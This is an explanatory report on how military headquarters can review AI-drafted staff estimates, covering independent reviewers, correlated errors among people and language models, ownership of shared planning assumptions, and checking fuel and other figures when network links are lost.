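The section that drafted an estimate can check it, or another section can. A headquarters can also set up a separate cell of a few officers from outside the sections, who check the draft without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. The table compares these arrangements for a fuel estimate, using invented times.

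| Reviewer | Time | Errors the reviewer is likely to see | Errors the reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics section, which drafted it | 30 minutes | Wrong fuel rates, missing idling hours | Habits that the whole section shares |
| Operations section | 1 hour | March times that don't match the movement plan | Technical errors about fuel |
| Separate cell | 3 hours | Errors that the first reviewer accepted | Errors in data that everyone uses, and facts that nobody wrote down |

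A logistics officer already knows the fuel rates and can phone the fuel point. But if the logistics section always forgets the fuel its own trucks burn, none of its officers will notice a draft that leaves it out. An operations officer might not notice a wrong fuel rate but knows how long the march will take. However, the hour spent checking the draft leaves that officer less time for planning.

The independent cell takes longest to check an estimate because its officers start with no background on it. They also need their own access to the data, which is hardest to arrange for classified reports. A battalion may have nobody to spare for a cell, in which case it would have to ask its brigade for help.

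Even when the first verdict is hidden from the cell, the cell still sees the model's figure in the draft. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathology experts sometimes abandoned a correct estimate after seeing the AI's. To avoid this, the cell can work out its own figure from the original reports before opening the draft, which is why the table allows it three hours.

### What a second reviewer adds

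Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of wrong estimates. If their misses are independent, meaning each reviewer is just as likely to miss a wrong estimate whether or not the other catches it, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them. If they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer catches nothing new, and both will miss 30%.

Most pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. If *m* is the share that each misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

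share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

| Correlation (*r*) | Both miss | Extra errors the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 16.8% |
| 0.4 | 17.4% | 12.6% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. If half of the errors are easy, and each reviewer catches 95% of those and 45% of the hard ones, each catches 70% overall. Both will miss about 15% of the errors, compared with 9% if every error were equally hard to see.

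Two reviewers can also miss fewer than 9% of errors if they look for different things. If one misses only wrong fuel rates and the other misses only wrong march times, together they miss nothing. This is a good reason to pair a logistics officer with an operations officer instead of a second logistics officer.

If an estimate has a 10% chance of error and an error would lose the staff 100 hours, adding an independent second reviewer reduces the expected loss by only another 2.1 hours, which doesn't justify three hours of the cell's time. If an error would lose 1,000 hours, the reduction is 21 hours, or 12.6 if the correlation is 0.4. A staff with one cell should therefore use it for the estimates that could do the most damage, provided the cell can check them.

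### Why two people miss the same error

A second reviewer who sees a sign-off may check less carefully, assuming that somebody has already done the work. The first reviewer may also be less careful if someone else will check the estimate later. Rank can make the problem worse. Perry (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, notes that military planners learn to speak up, but that rank, culture and organisational inertia often drown out dissent.

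A whole team can also adopt one bad answer. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 war game at the US Army War College in which one team asked an AI system for a plan early on. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits, and the team took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one member defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and the game had no comparison to show whether the team would have done better without AI.

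Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether two people catch more of an automated aid's errors than one. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow the aid's wrong instructions and to miss events it failed to report.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. In it, 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges and maps were always right. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between individuals and pairs. If each member of a pair had independently missed about 31% of the unannounced events, the pair would have missed only about 10%.

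The pairs worked at the same screen, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about two busy officers looking at the same display, but it provides little evidence about a cell that works separately.

Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction significantly reduced errors. Students who learned specifically about these two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed as many unannounced events as students with ordinary training. Ordering officers to double-check AI drafts may therefore prevent fewer errors than showing them examples of drafts that fooled other people.

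Hospitals face a similar problem when two nurses check a drug dose. If the first nurse says "I make it 5 millilitres, do you agree?", the second may simply agree. If the second nurse calculates the dose before hearing the first answer, the hospital has two answers to compare.

Putting the two reviewers in separate rooms and hiding their verdicts from each other doesn't help if both use the same faulty data. If the stock report lists a fuel truck that is under repair, the logistics section and the independent cell will both count it as available. One of them needs to use a different source, for example by phoning the maintenance section.

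### Using a language model as the second reviewer

A staff short of officers may ask a language model to check the draft. A model that also wrote the draft may repeat its own mistake. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports on models that checked answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after the researchers adjusted for how readily it accepted wrong answers in general.

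The same model can still be useful if it has a different job. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a model checking a finished draft can focus on one claim, look up its source, or compare several drafts and investigate where they differ. People can also write checklists that direct it to things every draft left out.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared two reviews by the same model with reviews by two different models, using 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had apparently written the material, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But this combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from using a different one. Song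 worked alone, and the study has not been peer-reviewed.

An officer who drafts with one company's model on GenAI.mil and checks with another's may miss errors, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A staff can't assume that a more accurate model will be a more independent reviewer.

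Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, and each model was wrong on roughly 30% of the items. Two of these models would therefore perform about as badly as the 0.4 row of the earlier table shows.

Kohli also calculated how many independent reviewers a panel is worth:

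effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *k* is the number of models. For nine models, the answer is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. "Right" here means matching the majority of 100 people, so some of the models' errors may have been defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

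*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Models from the same family shared more errors than models from different families on only one of its two datasets. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better sign of independence than which company made the model. Among 38 models, the pairs with the least similar writing structure had about half as much above-chance agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs.

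None of these studies tested staff estimates. Until one does, a staff can check a draft a little less urgently when two models agree, but should still have a person with other data check it.

### An assumption with no owner

Some errors appear only when one section uses another section's figure. Suppose the operations section plans for its combat vehicles to average 20 kilometres an hour on the main road. The logistics section's model copies that figure and uses it for ten fuel trucks, which will drive on dirt tracks from a fuel point 60 kilometres away. If each truck carries 2,500 gallons and drives around the clock, and loading time is ignored, the delivery estimate depends on the speed:

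| | Copied speed | Realistic speed |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 20 km/h | 15 km/h |
| Round trip | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| Trips per truck in a day | 4 | 3 |
| Fuel delivered in a day | 100,000 gallons | 75,000 gallons |

Both sections could check their own estimates and find nothing wrong. The figure of 20 is correct for the combat vehicles, and a logistics officer who looks it up will find it in the movement plan. Logistics thinks operations has checked the figure, but operations doesn't know logistics is using it for trucks.

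A figure can also go out of date in one section but not in another. If rain slows traffic on the main road and operations lowers the speed from 20 to 12, other sections may keep using 20. AI could make this more common if only some sections use it heavily. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, warns that inconsistent automation can leave interdependent teams working at very different speeds. His subject is office work in the national security agencies, but the same problem could arise between a section that redrafts its estimate every ten minutes and one that updates twice a day.

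Giving each assumption an owner and an expiry helps within one estimate, but when several sections use the same assumption, the staff also needs to know who depends on it. No trial found so far has tested the following procedure.

1. Each section lists the figures in its estimate that it took from another section.
2. The chief of staff gives each figure one owner, the section that would find out soonest if it were wrong. If sections use it under different conditions, the chief of staff splits it into separate assumptions.
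3. An officer from another section checks the figure against something outside the drafts, such as the times from the last convoy.
4. The owner enters it in one shared table, and the sections link to that table instead of retyping the number.
5. When the figure changes, the owner tells every section that uses it. Each replies with its new result or confirms that its estimate still holds.

For the example, the table might read:

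| Assumption | Value | Conditions | Owner | Checked by | Used by | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of combat vehicles | 20 km/h | Main road, dry | Operations | Engineers | Operations, air defence | If it rains |
| Speed of fuel trucks | 15 km/h | Dirt tracks, dry | Logistics | Operations | Logistics | If it rains |

Writing a section's name in the owner column won't necessarily make anyone check. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, although careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The replies in the last step give the staff evidence that somebody has looked at the figure.

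### AI drafts in a training rotation

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, three captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division describe using AI throughout a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The brigade produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. For one, the lead plans officer described the operation aloud at a map for 20 minutes, and half an hour later AI had turned the transcript into a draft order. The officers developed the courses of action themselves.

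The AI's drafts contained wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that mark an operation's progress) and invented names for other map features. Some time and distance calculations were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. Other sections could easily have reused those times, as logistics reused the speed in the example. The section chiefs caught the errors, and the captains say this was because the chiefs refused to treat AI output as validated.

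This is among the most direct evidence available, because real staff officers checked real AI drafts under time pressure. But the captains don't say how many errors the drafts contained, and they can describe only the errors that somebody found. They had also helped introduce the tools, and there was no comparison with a staff that worked without AI.

They recommend naming a validator for each type of product, controlling versions and keeping one authoritative source of information. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these measures is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it. But a validator for each product might not catch the wrong truck speed, because the speed would look correct in the movement plan and the error would appear only in the logistics estimate.

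The brigade's executive officer also had AI write questions for a meeting of the sections, which could help with errors between them. One question might be what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The officers had to answer the questions themselves, so a poor question wasted a little time but didn't put a wrong figure into the plan.

### Fewer producers and more expert checkers

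If AI can draft estimates quickly, a headquarters may need fewer people to write them. American University (2025) published an argument that large headquarters have reached diminishing returns and that AI agents could make staffs smaller and more effective. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* also calls for smaller command structures, partly because large, centralised staffs are vulnerable to attack.

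In War on the Rocks, Josh Richards and Gabe Arrington propose cutting staff more selectively, with the most cuts among people who produce information and the fewest among those with the experience to challenge it. They would start with running estimates, which take up much of a large staff's time. A smaller staff needs less equipment, gives off fewer radio signals and can spread out more easily, so it is harder for the enemy to find.

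This plan would put more of the staff's time into checking, where AI drafts create the most new work. But Richards and Arrington acknowledge that extra people also help a headquarters keep working after losing a section chief. Suppose each experienced logistician is unavailable 10% of the time. A section with only one would have nobody to check its estimates 10% of the time. Adding a second would reduce that to 1%, if their absences are independent. One missile could remove both, so it also matters that they work in different places.

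Cutting the officers who write estimates can also remove a source of independent answers. When four officers each work on part of an estimate, one may notice that another has used the wrong speed. If one model drafts everything, the same mistake can appear in every section's work. The enemy can exploit this with decoys and false signals, and Richards and Arrington warn that a headquarters with too few analysts may process a false picture very efficiently. The remaining experts will also need successors, and officers have traditionally learned to judge estimates by writing them.

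Cuts may fall on reviewers too. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, which is openly critical of the defence secretary, cites The Intercept's report that the Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 people to nine in early 2025. The centre worked to prevent and investigate civilian harm, not on staff estimates, but part of its job was to question other people's plans.

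Wilcox and Metcalf think it is too early to reorganise staffs around AI. In their experiments, language models lacked reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory. One of the models was GPT-4o, which is now old, so their technical objections may have weakened. They also observed a team holding on to a bad plan, a human behaviour that a better model won't necessarily change.

The Fort Polk rotation doesn't settle the question either, because the brigade added AI to its existing staff. The captains' account supports moving officers' time from drafting to checking, but not cutting their positions. Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to try different staff designs at one headquarters first. A useful trial would give a full staff and a smaller one drafts with the same planted errors, count how many each caught, then remove a section chief from both and count again.

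## Checking without a network connection

A second reviewer needs the headquarters' network connection to phone a distant depot or open the latest stock report. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, advises US forces to expect jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons to disrupt their connections in the next major war. If that happens, a language model on a laptop could still draft an estimate in a minute or two, but checking it might take hours.

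### How headquarters lose contact

An enemy can jam a radio link by transmitting noise on the frequencies it uses. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes how the US Army trained for this at Ivy Mass, an exercise for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado in April and May 2026. Engineers connected a small device to the communications systems in the division's vehicles, where it imitated jamming without transmitting anything. Soldiers had to work out whether they were facing an attack, a hardware fault or a broken cable, then switch to their backup systems. In combat, destroying the nearest jammer wouldn't end the jamming, because others further away would continue at a lower intensity.

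A strike can cut the link at either the headquarters or the data centre. TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’* calls data centres in the Middle East easy targets for cheap missiles. If one is hit, a headquarters may lose the AI model and files stored at the data centre, even if its radios still work.

A headquarters may also stop transmitting on purpose, because its signals show the enemy where it is. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* gives the example of Ukrainian strikes on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka.

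| Cause | What may still work | What the reviewer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Cables, messengers, some late or incomplete radio messages | Dependable answers from distant units |
| Damage to the headquarters' own equipment | Messengers, a neighbouring unit's radio | Most outside contact until someone repairs it |
| Damage to a distant data centre | Radio and telephone | The hosted model and any files stored there |
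| Deliberate silence | Incoming broadcasts, cables, messengers | The chance to ask a question by radio |

A reviewer needs current reports to tell whether the facts in a draft are still true, and the source documents to tell whether the model copied them correctly. Without a network connection, the reviewer may lack one or both. They may also be unable to reach the analyst who could say whether several reports share a source. If the staff can't use a hosted model for a second opinion, the only model available to review the draft may be the local one that wrote it.

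The headquarters may still have contact with nearby units. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps will evaluate software that links radios, phones and drones directly, without a distant server. A reviewer could use such a network to ask a nearby maintenance section how many trucks are running.

### How local models compare with hosted ones

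The military already has AI that works offline. Sherwood's *How a grassroots Air Force team built the future of AI* describes RAPID, which airmen built to run on a single machine without the internet. Companies offer local models too. EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate* announces one for the Army and claims that it cuts error rates by up to 37% on six new tests, but doesn't name the model used for comparison.

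More evidence is available for the company's earlier model. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, trained an open OpenAI model on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. They compared it with GPT-5, then a leading hosted model, on four sets of military questions at three levels of reasoning effort. Three other tests also include models small enough to run locally:

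- *ARMOR 2025* (2026) asks questions about military rules, such as the treatment of prisoners.
- Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, gave 20 models ten fictitious crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. The models wrote mission analyses, which the researchers scored against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts.
- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, asked nine models for tactical decisions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945.

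| Test | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| FitzGerald and colleagues, military questions | EdgeRunner 20B: 3 wins, 7 ties, 2 losses | GPT-5 |
| *ARMOR 2025*, military rules | 69–84% in most categories (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and others) | Above 93% in most categories (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and others) |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, mission analysis | 37.8% (Gemma 4 31B) | 53.4% (GPT-6 Astra), 61.8% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
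| Li and colleagues, tactical decisions | 0.17–0.22 out of 1 (three models on a laptop) | 0.84 out of 1 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The EdgeRunner result is the most encouraging for local models, but it is weaker than it looks. A "tie" means only that the difference was not statistically significant. On questions for combat medics at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 32% more errors than GPT-5, and this still counted as a tie. The company also wrote the tests, keeps them secret and used another language model to grade the answers. Most of the questions test knowledge of military publications, which is only part of what writing an estimate requires.

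Gemma 4 31B came last of the 20 models on mission analysis, which is closer to a staff's work. A powerful laptop or a small local server could probably run Gemma. GLM-5.3, which anyone can also download, scored 55.6%, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra, but it probably needs far more computing power than a battalion carries. A language model assigned these scores. The test included no briefs written by people, so it can't show whether a human staff would have done better than 61.8%.

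The three models that Li and colleagues ran on a laptop are much smaller than EdgeRunner 20B, so their scores can't be used to predict how well it would do. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the three models that judged the answers. Nobody appears to have run the same local model on both simple questions and mission analysis, so it is unclear whether local models do worse on complex work because of the work or because the tests used different models.

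A disconnected staff also has less information to give its model. When Li and colleagues removed 40% of the sentences from each scenario, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and with 60% removed it fell to 0.52. The models often based the decision on what remained, such as a comparison of troop numbers, and did not consistently respond more cautiously or request the missing information.

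In the mission analyses, about 60% of the requirements that models failed were plain omissions. A reviewer who can't look through the original documents will find these especially hard to notice.

Drafting is still fast on modest equipment. FitzGerald and colleagues measured the open model that EdgeRunner 20B is based on at 95 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on a high-end MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air. They estimate that the average answer, including reasoning, is 2,625 tokens long, which would take about half a minute on the Pro and about two minutes on the Air.

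### Three days without a stock report

Suppose a brigade's fuel depot is 50 kilometres from its headquarters. At 0600 on Monday it reported 40,000 gallons, and it issues between 8,000 and 12,000 gallons a day. The headquarters has heard nothing since, and it is now 0600 on Thursday. A battalion needs 10,000 gallons from the depot tonight, and the local model writes:

> The depot holds 40,000 gallons and the battalion needs 10,000. This leaves 30,000 gallons, so fuel supports the plan.

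The subtraction is correct, and 40,000 matches the latest report, but that was the stock on Monday. The depot has now been issuing fuel for three days:

- least remaining: 40,000 − 3 × 12,000 = 4,000 gallons
- most remaining: 40,000 − 3 × 8,000 = 16,000 gallons

The depot could be 6,000 gallons short or have 6,000 to spare, so even a correct calculation from Monday's figure is no help in deciding whether the battalion can go.

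| Age of the report | Least remaining | Most remaining | Enough for the battalion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 40,000 | 40,000 | Yes |
| 1 day | 28,000 | 32,000 | Yes |
| 2 days | 16,000 | 24,000 | Yes |
| 3 days | 4,000 | 16,000 | Unknown |
| 4 days | 0 | 8,000 | No |

The staff can work out in advance how long the report will be good enough for this decision:

age limit = (last count − amount needed) / highest daily use = (40,000 − 10,000) / 12,000 = 2.5 days.

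If the battalion needed 25,000 gallons, the age limit would be 1.25 days, or 30 hours. The limit depends on the decision as well as on how fast the stock changes.

The calculation assumes that the depot has received no fuel and lost none. The depot's silence may be a reason to doubt this, because a strike that destroyed its radio could also have burned its fuel. The true figure could be below 4,000 gallons.

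With a working link, a reviewer could check the stock in a five-minute call. Without one, a messenger driving at 25 kilometres an hour would need four hours for the round trip. The trip may still be worthwhile. If there is a 50% chance that the depot has too little fuel, and arriving to find too little would delay the battalion by 20 hours, checking avoids an expected delay of 10 hours. The same trip would have been a waste of time on Tuesday, because even the highest daily use would have left 28,000 gallons.

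### Preparing to check offline

The procedure below is an inference from these examples, not Army doctrine, and no trial found so far has tested it.

1. While the network works, store dated maps, current planning factors and the passages that support each input.
2. Print the age of every input beside the result.
3. Set an age beyond which nobody may use a figure.
4. Keep practising a manual method.
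5. Queue the checks that have to wait, and list the decisions that depend on them.

The staff should store the text of the cited passages, because a reference to a document doesn't help someone who can't open it. In one of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' scenarios, a paragraph listed seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited that paragraph three times in one brief but referred to the governments only as "willing regional partners". An officer with only the brief and no network connection could not have found out who they were.

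Stored passages can still be out of date. For example, a survey saved on Monday won't include a bridge collapse on Wednesday. Classified passages may also be too sensitive to keep on a laptop that the enemy could capture, which would make some claims about the enemy impossible to check.

A spreadsheet should calculate each input's age from when someone observed the fact. If the depot counted its fuel on Monday, the report arrived on Tuesday and an officer copied it into the estimate on Wednesday, the figure is three days old on Thursday, not one. The age should always be visible, because the last number received may stay on the screen after the link fails.

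The page should also name the model that wrote the draft. ExecutiveBiz's *Legion Intelligence Introduces Edge AI Offerings* (2026) describes a device that switches automatically from hosted models to local ones when the network fails. Without a label, a reviewer might not realise that a weaker model had taken over halfway through the morning. The fuel result could read:

> The depot has 4,000 to 16,000 gallons of fuel. The last count, 40,000 gallons, was taken 72 hours ago, and the age limit for tonight's move is 60 hours. **The last count has expired and should not be used.** The local model wrote this draft.

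Different inputs need different age limits. In the earlier convoy example, enemy guns with a range of 25 kilometres were 27 kilometres from the road. At 20 kilometres an hour, they could drive close enough in six minutes, so yesterday's report of their position is far too old. A day-old fuel count, however, would be good enough for tonight's move. When a figure passes its age limit, the staff can still plan with the range of values it could now have. A move that needs 3,000 gallons would work even if the depot had only 4,000, provided the depot had suffered no losses.

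The manual method requires a printed table of rates, the force list and a calculator. It still works if the laptop fails, and it gives the staff a second answer that doesn't come from the same model. Officers can practise it during exercises that cut the network. According to Feeney, units at Ivy Mass sent hundreds of reports about overcoming interference, compared with two or three in a typical exercise. This suggests the soldiers got much more practice at working through disruption, but it doesn't show how accurate their estimates were.

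The queue of deferred checks might look like this on Thursday morning:

| Check | Decision that depends on it | Answer needed by | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much fuel does the depot have? | Whether the battalion moves tonight | 1400 today | Send a messenger by 1000 |
| Is the bridge at Corley undamaged? | Which road the convoy takes | 1900 today | Use the western road |
| Is there a newer edition of the fuel rates? | Saturday's supply request | Friday evening | Use the stored edition and say so |

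A company executive told TechRadar that his firm's AI systems, when disconnected, store data until the link returns. A staff can save its questions in the same way. The link may last only a few minutes, so the most urgent questions should go first, worded so that someone can answer them in a few words, such as "How many gallons did you have at 0600 today?" If the headquarters has stopped transmitting on purpose, the commander has to decide whether an answer is worth the risk of revealing its position.

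Some answers will arrive after the staff has acted, so the list should also include the unit to warn if a check fails. That unit may be out of contact too, so the staff can write the order so that the battalion sends one vehicle ahead to the depot and waits if the vehicle finds less than 10,000 gallons. The battalion can then make the check without a link to headquarters.
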